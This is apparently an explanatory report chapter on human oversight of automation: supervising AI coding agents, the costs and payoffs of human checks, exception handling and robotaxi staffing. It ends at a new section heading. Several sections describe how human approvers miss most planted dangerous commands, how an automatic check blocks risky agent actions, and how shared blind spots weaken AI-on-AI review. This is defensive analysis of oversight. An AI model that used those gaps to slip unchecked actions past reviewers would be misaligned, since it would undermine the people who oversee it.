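Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the NRC reviewed methods for dividing work between people and machines in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025). They say designers should ask whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. The answer to both questions is rarely yes, so people usually keep part of the job.

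Rare events make it hard to show that complete automation is achievable. The AI at Yokkaichi ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a human takeover, but that doesn't mean it would never need one. If problems occur at random at a constant rate, a trouble-free run of $H$ hours shows with 95 per cent confidence only that they happen less than about once every $H/3$ hours. For the Yokkaichi test, that is once every 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four trouble-free years would extend the limit to about 16 months, provided that the model and the plant stayed the same. Yokkaichi's staff replaced the model with a more stable version in April 2022, so the earlier test is weaker evidence about the software they used afterwards.

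A plant can accept that uncertainty if a failure only wastes some steam and an operator can take over. A nuclear regulator can't wait thousands of years to see how often a reactor has a serious accident, so it has to rely on analysis, simulator tests and the physics of the design. In many reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows down as the core gets hotter, without any machine or person having to act.

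Safety features that need no operator can still depend on people. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a cooling system driven by natural circulation, which might not work properly if someone left a valve closed after maintenance. The operator has less to do during an accident, but the mistake may go unnoticed until the system is needed, so keeping the plant safe also requires people to check the maintenance work.

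A firm may also leave the last few functions unautomated because automating them would take more time than it saves. ENEOS chose a task that operators performed often, and it left conventional control in place where that already worked well. If each round of valve adjustments took an operator one minute, the AI would save 584 hours a year. If engineers had spent 3,000 hours developing it, the firm would need about five years to recover that time. The firm would never recover the time on a task that comes up only twice a year, and the engineers would also have few examples to test the software on.

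Even those 584 hours might not reduce the wage bill, because an operator must still be there to answer the alarms. The firm saves wages only when it can give the operator other useful work, remove a whole post, or have the same crew run more equipment, as NuScale proposed for its reactors.

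## How do people supervise AI agents in software and office work?

At Yokkaichi, operators checked the AI's proposed valve settings for six months before they let it control the valves. People who use AI agents often move from approving proposals to letting the agent act in the same way, but each user decides when to switch and can do it by changing a setting.

Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programming. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, found that programming accounted for nearly half of the actions it sampled from agents its customers had built. Office work is a growing share of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 per cent of sessions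 between October 2025 and April 2026.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find overdue invoices and send each customer a reminder. The manager can supervise it in four ways:

- *Approving each step*: the agent waits for permission before it opens the accounts or sends an email.
- *Interrupting*: the agent works without asking, and the manager stops it on seeing it write to a customer who has already paid.
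- *Answering questions*: the agent asks whether an invoice that is one day late counts as overdue.
- *Reviewing the result*: the manager reads all the reminders before any of them goes out.

The four kinds of supervision take different amounts of effort. If the agent has 50 reminders to send, approving each email takes 50 decisions, while answering one question about late invoices may settle a dozen cases. Review is useful here only if the agent saves the emails as drafts.

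People also supervise agents before the work starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, who set limits for their agents in advance and planned the work with them. People keep more of this specifying than of the later work. In the Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. These shares are approximate because an AI model identified the decisions and classified them by who made them.

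### What Anthropic measured

The February 2026 study used data from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions, which it divided into *turns*. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. For agents that customers had built, Anthropic could see only separate *tool calls*, which are single actions such as editing a file.

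Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions.

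These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show how much a typical user changes. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred fewer approvals from the start.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that staff put less effort into control without getting worse results, but Anthropic counted interventions, not the time they took. If the average intervention became 64 per cent longer, staff spent as much time intervening per session as before.

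Anthropic found some sign of human involvement in 87 per cent of the tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A long, complex task can have a smaller share of supervised actions even if the person supervises it in the same way, because someone who approves a plan and reviews the result makes two decisions whether the agent takes ten actions or 200.

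### Why agents stop and why people interrupt

Anthropic also had its model sort the reasons for 500,000 human interruptions and for the agent's own stops in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
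| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

People therefore often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In at least 14 per cent of cases, the person simply took the work back. Users could also prevent some of the agent's own stops more easily than others. Giving the agent the right access at the start would avoid its requests for passwords, but a choice between two designs may need the user's judgement however capable the agent is.

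Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous.

Independent data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. By September 2026, Claude Code was asking for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted 4.5 per cent. These developers are early adopters working on public projects, so they may give the agent different tasks from those that Anthropic's wider group of users give it. The two studies may also have counted questions differently.

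Baumann and colleagues also counted what users did after the agent finished a turn. After about 46 per cent of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Users therefore objected about ten times as often after a turn as during it. Anthropic's February figures on approvals and interruptions don't include these later objections, which were by far the largest part of supervision in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied.

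### Why less approval need not mean less supervision

A person who stops approving each action can spend the time watching for trouble or reviewing the result. Anthropic interprets its data as showing this shift between new users, who check actions beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, and experienced users, who let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing permission, whereas someone who has turned approvals off can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals.

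Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Careful users could have the same approval rate if only 3 per cent of requests were bad. But in a test with 1,053 paid software testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

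In a test by Anthropic, people approving an AI agent's commands caught one dangerous command in seven, while an automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than if they had been working on their own code. Even so, people who catch so few dangerous commands give up little protection when they stop approving each step, provided that something else catches those commands.

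In August 2026, Anthropic made this automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic said in October that it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps. The approval rates from February therefore come from a version of the product that most new users of these plans no longer see.

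Users look harder at plans than at individual permission requests, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval and 3 per cent of the permission requests. A plan may be easier to judge because it shows what the agent intends to do, while a single command may mean little on its own. Users may also reject a plan because they have thought of something better, rather than because they have found a mistake. For the manager with 50 reminders, approving the list of customers once could be quicker and safer than approving 50 emails.

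Reviewing an agent's finished code can't replace every approval of its actions, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password file may leave no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't report using more safeguards. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, but it gives no reason to assume that people who approve actions less carefully make up for it through code review or other safeguards.

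### Do people step in at the right moments?

The interruption rate doesn't show whether users catch an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in nine of 100 turns, and the user interrupts nine turns. The rate is 9 per cent whether the user caught every mistake or none. Researchers must also know which turns contained mistakes, and Anthropic's February study has no such record. The study also can't show whether the agent asked its questions at the right moments, as the company acknowledges.

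Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the code that the basic checks didn't detect. The participants knew these checks were incomplete, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

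Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that looking longer would have revealed more defects. The amount of typing and mouse movement did not predict whether participants would fix the defect. Those who fixed it spent a larger share of their time without typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, so a log of clicks and messages can make a careful reviewer look idle.

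Skill mattered too, with advanced programmers fixing 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, although each group had only six or seven people. Participants readily recognised that the code was wrong when a failed check pointed to the problem. An organisation can therefore help reviewers by writing better tests, but reviewers may then trust a passed test too much, which is a form of automation bias. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

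### Is reviewing AI-written work the bottleneck?

An agent can produce work faster than a person can check it. According to Anthropic, a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and the agent writes an average of 2,400 words in each. Reading all of that at 240 words a minute would take 40 minutes.

The fan-out formula implies that a person can supervise fewer agents as the agents get faster, if each review takes as long as before. Suppose an agent works on a change to a program for ten minutes, and a person then needs five minutes to review it and assign the next one. The person can look after three agents and finish 12 changes an hour. If a new model needs only five minutes for the same work, the person can look after only two agents and still finishes 12 changes an hour. Output rises only if more people review the work or each review takes less time.

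*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 *pull requests* from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the program. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

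The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. For every 100 pull requests at the start, these figures imply roughly the following:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
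| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more changes and commenting on more of them, but the number that no person reviewed had grown ninefold. Automatic reviewers covered much of this gap, checking about 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 per cent.

The evidence on whether the software stayed as good is limited. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

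The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so the number of changes may have been unusually large. But surveys suggest that the pressure on reviewers extends beyond this company. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, where the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Of those who answered the question, 71 per cent agreed that their reviews had shifted toward larger questions such as design and purpose, and 14 per cent disagreed.

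Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the work of human reviewers. Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for reviews had no less difficulty keeping up. The busiest reviewers may be the most likely to try these tools, so this doesn't prove that the tools are useless. But *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after open-source projects adopted an AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests, with 14 per cent more comments on each, or about 25 per cent more comments in total. Part of the increase came from contributors submitting more changes.

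An agent may also save one person time while leaving someone else to check its work. A newcomer to an open-source project can have an agent write a large change in a few minutes, and a volunteer then has to judge whether it is any good. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about 61 per cent of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 26 per cent called them a major one. Like the shop assistant who loads the delivery robot, these reviewers do work that the machine's user may not count.

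Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put a change through AI review and correct it before asking a colleague to review it. This moves effort from the reviewer back to the author. It reduces total effort only if the author can find and fix the problems faster than the reviewer could, which seems likely for an author who knows what the change is meant to do, but less likely for one who hasn't read the agent's code.

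### Do agents save time overall?

In the best-known trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial in early 2025. It asked the developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Wu and colleagues note that the developers believed AI had sped them up.

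That result is now out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero.

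These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

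Agents have also made the time people spend on a task harder to measure. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was busy, then found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken them. An agent may run for an hour but need a person for only ten minutes. Recording the full hour in a trial overstates the human effort, while recording only the ten minutes omits the time the person needs to get back into the task.

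He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's number of pull requests to about 1.5 times its earlier level at the company that set out to double its output. The company didn't assign the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The figure also covers only the people who submit changes, not the time spent reviewing them. If a change used to take its author 300 minutes and a reviewer 30, and the author now needs 200, the total falls from 330 minutes to 230. Review would have to take 130 minutes per change before the saving disappeared. To know how close it is to that point, a company has to record its reviewers' time as well as its authors' output.

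## When does it pay to keep a person in control?

A company can work out whether checking a machine's work is worth the money if it knows how long its people spend checking, how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors a checker catches, and what an error costs if nobody catches it.

### What a check is worth

In an invented example, an insurer enters claims into its records. A clerk takes 30 minutes per claim at $1 a minute and gets 1 per cent of claims wrong. Each error costs $1,000, which adds an average of $10 per claim and brings the total to $40. A machine enters a claim for $1 but gets 5 per cent wrong. If it works unattended, the total is $51 per claim, so the clerk is cheaper.

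The insurer could instead pay the clerk to spend six minutes checking each of the machine's claims. Suppose the clerk catches 80 per cent of the errors and re-enters those claims by hand for $30 each. Five of every 100 claims contain errors, so the clerk catches four and misses one.

| Cost per claim (invented figures) | Clerk | Machine, unattended | Machine, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the claim | $30 | $1 | $1 |
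| Checking it | – | – | $6 |
| Redoing claims with caught errors | – | – | $1.20 |
| Errors nobody catches | $10 | $50 | $10 |
| Total | $40 | $51 | $18.20 |

One claim in 100 is wrong, the same as when the clerk did everything, but human time per claim falls from 30 minutes to 7.2.

In general, let $p$ be the machine's error rate, $d$ the share of errors the checker catches, $L$ the loss from an uncaught error and $r$ the cost of repairing a caught one. The cost of the check, $c$, is the checker's wage multiplied by the time the check takes. The checker finds an error in a share $p \times d$ of all tasks, and each find avoids the loss $L$ but costs $r$ to put right. The check therefore pays when

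$$p\,d\,(L - r) > c$$

In the example, the left side is $38.80 and the check costs $6. If the insurer needed a specialist at $5 a minute, the same check would cost $30 and would still pay, but by only $8.80.

### Human effort falls in steps

Dividing $c$ by $d(L - r)$ gives the error rate at which checking stops paying:

| Case | Checking stops paying below an error rate of |
|---|---|
| The example above | 0.77% |
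| Checkers catch only 40% of errors | 1.55% |
| An error costs $100,000 | 0.0075% |

A machine that gets 0.5 per cent of claims wrong could work unattended if each error costs $1,000. If each error costs $100,000, a person would have to check every claim until the machine made fewer than about one error in 13,000 claims. The amount of human effort worth paying for therefore depends as much on the cost of an error as on the machine's autonomy.

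It also changes unevenly as the machine improves. With errors at $1,000 each, the cheapest arrangement takes this much human time:

| Machine's error rate | Cheapest arrangement | Human minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Clerk does everything | 30 |
| 14% | Machine, checked | 9.4 |
| 5% | Machine, checked | 7.2 |
| 1% | Machine, checked | 6.2 |
| 0.7% | Machine, unattended | 0 |

Going from 15 to 14 per cent saves over 20 minutes per claim. The further drop to 1 per cent is much harder to achieve but saves only about three more minutes, because the clerk still has to read every claim.

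If the machine's error rate is 0.7 per cent, removing the human check raises the number of errors that get through from 14 to 70 in 10,000 claims. That is still fewer than the clerk's 100, and the check costs more than it saves. But if the insurer has promised no more than 20 errors in 10,000 claims, it has to keep the check.

### False alarms and shared blind spots

The formula leaves out several things, most of which reduce the value of a check. For example, checkers sometimes reject correct work. If the clerk needlessly re-enters 5 per cent of the correct claims, that adds about $1.50 to the cost per claim, and checking pays only if the error rate is above about 0.96 per cent, rather than 0.77.

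The share of errors that people catch also tends to fall when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.77 per cent, a clerk who catches 80 per cent of errors finds one in about 160 claims. If long runs of correct claims lower the catch rate to 40 per cent, the insurer is paying for a check that stopped being worthwhile some time ago. The insurer can measure the catch rate by planting a few known errors and counting how many the clerk notices.

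Errors can also be correlated. A second checker with the same training as the first will probably miss many of the same errors. After the first check, 1 per cent of claims are still wrong. A second check costs $6 and would save $7.76 if it caught 80 per cent of those errors, but it loses money if it catches less than about 62 per cent.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn of the same problem when one AI checks another. They argue that shared blind spots produce false confidence, because an AI is likely to miss an error made by a similar system. An automatic check may cost almost nothing, so it can be worth having even if it catches few errors. But it becomes a danger if the firm overestimates how many it catches and drops the human check.

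### When somebody else pays for the error

So far the insurer has paid for every error. Suppose instead that it bears only $100 of each $1,000 loss and customers bear the other $900. Those customers may never trace the mistake.

| Arrangement | Cost to the insurer | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk does everything | $31 | $40 |
| Machine, checked | $9.20 | $18.20 |
| Machine, unattended | $6 | $51 |

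The insurer now saves money by dropping the check, although that arrangement is the most expensive when everyone's costs are added up. Catalini and colleagues call this a market failure, in which it becomes "privately rational" for firms to use AI systems whose work nobody has verified. Holding the insurer liable for the full $1,000 would make the check worthwhile for it again.

Catalini and colleagues think this will become a general problem, because the cost of automating a task falls quickly with better computing while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They sort work by these two costs:

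| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They point out that the first popular AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. As AI agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes, more work moves into the runaway risk zone, and the time of people who can verify it becomes the scarce resource.

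The high cost of checking a machine's work doesn't by itself justify leaving the machine unattended. If checking a claim cost $60, an insurer that bore the full loss would go back to the clerk at $40 rather than leave the machine unattended at $51. In this example, the runaway risk arises only if checks are costly and the insurer doesn't bear the full loss. Liability rules are therefore at least as important as cheaper verification.

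Catalini and colleagues also expect capable checkers to become rarer, partly because juniors will get less practice. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators. Meanwhile, experts are turning their own knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them.

This argument is theoretical, and it assumes that verification will remain limited by human time. Some checking already takes less human time. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Catalini and colleagues urge firms to invest in tools that make an agent's actions easier to inspect. How serious the shortage becomes depends on whether such tools improve as fast as the agents.

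### One check for several steps

A firm can also save checking time by letting an AI complete several steps before a person looks at the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who has an AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then checks only the report.

In their model, the AI repeats a run of steps until the result passes the check. If the final check takes time $t$ and the AI completes each step with probability $q_1, q_2, \ldots$, the expected human time is

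$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots}$$

Each extra step makes success less likely, but it doesn't add another check. Here is their worked example, which has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one AI attempt, with check | AI success rate | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

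Choosing the method that takes the least human time for each step separately takes 35.4 units in total. Giving all three steps to the AI and checking only the final result takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The AI does the second step badly, and if that were the only step, having a person do it would take less human time. But giving it to a person here would interrupt the AI's run, and the time-consuming first step would then need its own check.

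The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues compare two orders of the same four steps, two of which suit AI. If the suitable steps alternate with the others, people do all four by hand, which takes 28 units. If the suitable steps are next to each other, the AI does both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2. Counting the steps AI can do would not show this difference, since the count is the same in both workflows.

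Gains from better AI also come unevenly in this model, as in the insurer's case. Small improvements may save little until one makes a longer run of AI steps worthwhile, and then several steps move to the AI at once.

However, the saving depends heavily on how reliably the person checks the results. In the three-step example, the AI gets everything right only about once in four attempts, so the person has to recognise an average of three failures before accepting a good result. Demirer and colleagues assume that the person recognises every failure. If the person missed one bad result in five, about 37 per cent of the accepted results would be wrong, compared with about 2 per cent for the third step done alone. The saving would also look even larger, because the person would stop sooner.

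They also assume that each new attempt is independent of the last, but an AI that misunderstood a request once may misunderstand it again. Another assumption is that checking the end of a long run takes no longer than checking the last step. They note that chaining would still save time if each extra step lengthened the check by less than the time needed to handle that step separately.

Data on how people use AI fit the model. Demirer and colleagues combined records of AI use with the order of tasks in American occupations and in documented business processes. They had a language model put the occupational tasks in order, while practitioners had set the order of the business processes. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than they would be by chance, and AI was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring ones. AI did a smaller share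 of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered. Neighbouring steps may also go to AI together for reasons other than chaining, such as using the same software.

### Passing up only the exceptions

The insurer can check some claims and not others. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, checking all the $1,000 claims doesn't pay. But suppose the machine can mark the 10 per cent of claims for which its confidence is lowest, and these contain 80 per cent of its errors. The marked claims then have an error rate of 4 per cent, which makes them well worth checking. The rest have a rate of about 0.1 per cent, which is too low to justify checking them. Averaged over all claims, checking only the marked ones costs 60 cents per claim and saves about $3.10.

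Firms have long organised human work in this way. Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs, 2023). *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why this makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve which problem. Production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. This spares specialists from spending time on routine work and workers from learning things they will rarely need.

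They also give the number of workers a specialist can help. Suppose each worker, or machine, solves a share $z$ of its problems, and each exception takes up $h$ of a helper's time, measured against the time one task takes. Each machine then occupies $h(1 - z)$ of the helper, who can serve

$$n = \frac{1}{h\,(1 - z)}$$

machines. If an exception takes a tenth as long as a task, one helper can serve 50 machines that solve 80 per cent of their problems, 100 that solve 90 per cent, or 1,000 that solve 99 per cent. Like fan-out, this is a ceiling.

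The formula leaves out the harm caused by waiting. *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages* (Chen and Suen, 2016) found that when problems become more urgent, the best organisation has fewer layers, and employees at each level solve harder problems themselves. By the same reasoning, it can be worth spending more to make a driverless taxi handle a blocked street alone than to make a claims machine handle an odd form, because the form can wait until morning.

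*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviewed the early empirical research and concluded that it supported many of the theory's main implications. That evidence comes from people working in firms. In the theory, workers know when they can't solve a problem, and a failed attempt produces nothing. Many machines can't detect when they have failed. The insurer's machine, for example, enters a wrong claim without detecting the error and causes a $1,000 loss.

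A machine's ability to detect its own failures is worth a lot. Suppose the machine still fails on 5 per cent of claims but detects four out of five failures and sends those claims to the clerk, who enters them by hand. The cost is $1 for the machine, $1.20 for the clerk and $10 for the one error in 100 that gets through, or $12.20 in total. Checking every claim would cost $6 more and take 7.2 human minutes instead of 1.2, for the same number of errors. It would become cheaper only if the machine also sent the clerk more than 20 claims in every 100 needlessly.

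### Which people should help the machines?

A helper is useful only for tasks that the machine can't solve and the helper can. Suppose that helping with a task the machine can't solve takes a quarter as long as doing a whole task. One person can then help 20 machines that each solve 80 per cent of their tasks. A helper who can solve 95 per cent raises the number completed from 16 of every 20 to 19, a gain of three tasks in the time the helper would need to do one alone. A helper who can solve only 84 per cent adds 0.8 of a task and would get slightly more done working alone.

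Better machines raise this bar. In Ide and Talamàs's model, helping AI produces more than working alone only above these levels, again with exceptions that take a quarter as long as a task:

| Share of problems the AI solves | AI agents per helper | Share the helper must be able to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 84.2% |
| 90% | 40 | 92.3% |
| 99% | 400 | 99.2% |

As its machines improve, a firm therefore needs fewer helpers per machine, but the helpers must be more expert. The firm may not be able to fill these jobs with the people whose routine work the machines took over.

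Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI, which can do tasks by itself as well as advise people, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise, perhaps because a regulator doesn't allow more. In their model, total output is higher with autonomous AI, because restricting AI to advice leaves some computing capacity idle. But the least knowledgeable workers gain most from non-autonomous AI, which helps them with hard problems without competing for their routine work. The most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, since they can help many agents at once.

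The effect on jobs also depends on how much the AI knows. An autonomous AI that knows as much as a typical worker moves some people from routine work to solving exceptions, while one that knows as much as a specialist moves some specialists back into routine work. Total pay rises in both cases, but people whose knowledge matches the AI's always earn less.

Ide and Talamàs suggest that differences in AI's autonomy explain why studies of its effects at work seem to disagree. Several studies of AI that gave advice found that it helped the least skilled workers most. Other research found that AI complements skilled workers and replaces less skilled ones, which fits Ide and Talamàs's results for basic autonomous AI.

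The finding that autonomy raises output isn't enough to decide whether a person must approve an AI's actions. In the model, failing to solve a problem loses only the output that a solution would have produced. If an autonomous system can make a $100,000 mistake, requiring approval may prevent losses much larger than the output it gives up.

### What robotaxis save on labour

Taxis show why a firm that removes a person has to count all the work that remains. According to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019), carmakers expected demand to soar if they could cut the cost of self-driving taxis to $1 a mile or less, compared with about $3 for ride-hailing at the time. Some researchers set the labour cost of a robotaxi to zero.

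Besides driving, taxi drivers clean the car, answer passengers' questions and deal with accidents, and a robotaxi service still needs people to do this work. For *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) rode in robotaxis and interviewed 13 experts. They found that technicians clean and start up the vehicles, remote staff answer passengers' questions and respond to requests from the cars, and field agents go out to incidents. Mechanics maintain sensors as well as brakes. *Shared Roadways* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026) adds smaller jobs that a robotaxi can't do, such as waking a sleeping passenger or closing a door left open.

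Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, modelled the costs of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service, using observations, documents and interviews with 27 experts. They found that robotaxis cost less to operate, although labour remained a significant expense. If jobs moved from traditional taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57 to 76 per cent, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay more.

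Of every 100 jobs in the taxi service, 24 to 43 would therefore remain. If the remaining workers earned 20 per cent more on average (an invented figure), the wage bill would fall by 48 to 71 per cent.

These results are model estimates, not counts of jobs lost. Salvador (2026) points out in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that they depend on assumptions about how many vehicles each worker can support and how the services operate. They also cover only frontline work, not software development. The number of trips might change too. If robotaxis doubled it and staffing rose in proportion, 48 to 86 jobs would remain for every 100 taxi jobs.

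Remote help probably accounts for few of the remaining jobs. At Waymo's 2026 ratio of about 43 cars per agent on duty, two or three agents could support 100 cars. Most of the workers in the model would then have to be people who clean, repair and retrieve the vehicles, and better driving software would do little to reduce their work.

Kaplan and colleagues found that costs were highly sensitive to having few vehicles per worker, but that firms reached economies of scale fairly quickly. Simple division shows why. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour:

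| Vehicles per worker | Labour cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $30 |
| 5 | $6 |
| 20 | $1.50 |
| 40 | $0.75 |

Having each person oversee five vehicles instead of one saves $24 an hour per vehicle, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 75 cents. The second change could easily cost more than it saves if passengers have to wait longer for help. Kaplan and colleagues likewise advise firms to weigh small savings on labour against the effects on passengers and workers.

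In one model, how far and how intensively robotaxis drove affected their competitiveness more than any other factor. A robotaxi costs the firm money even when it is parked, whereas ride-hailing drivers own their cars and can stay at home when demand is low. Suppose a robotaxi costs $100 a day plus $3 per ride, and a human driver costs $12 per ride. The robotaxi is cheaper if it gives more than 11 rides a day, and at 25 rides a day, each ride costs $7. But an extra robotaxi bought only for rush hour might give six rides a day, at almost $20 each. Human drivers would be cheaper for those rides, even if the robotaxi drove perfectly and never needed help.

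Truslow and Higgins argue on these grounds that services combining robotaxis with human drivers could last rather than give way to full automation. Lyft, which would benefit from such services, funded their research, though their employer, the Eno Center for Transportation, kept editorial control. Prices give their argument some support. Salvador, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, although the gap has narrowed.

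Passengers may also value a person for reasons other than driving. Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, includes a survey of 1,694 people in the Washington area in October 2021. On average, they would pay extra for an autonomous ride only if an attendant was on board. Few could have tried a robotaxi by then, so their answers may differ now. An attendant on every ride would cancel most of the labour saving unless passengers paid enough extra to cover the attendant's wages.

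## What must people and machines tell each other when a task changes hands?

Most of the help robotaxis get from people is brief. A car sends a question, someone at a desk answers it, and the car drives on. For those few seconds, each needs information that only the other has, because the person is doing part of the car's task without being in the street and the car is relying on an answer it may be unable to check.

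### What joint work requires
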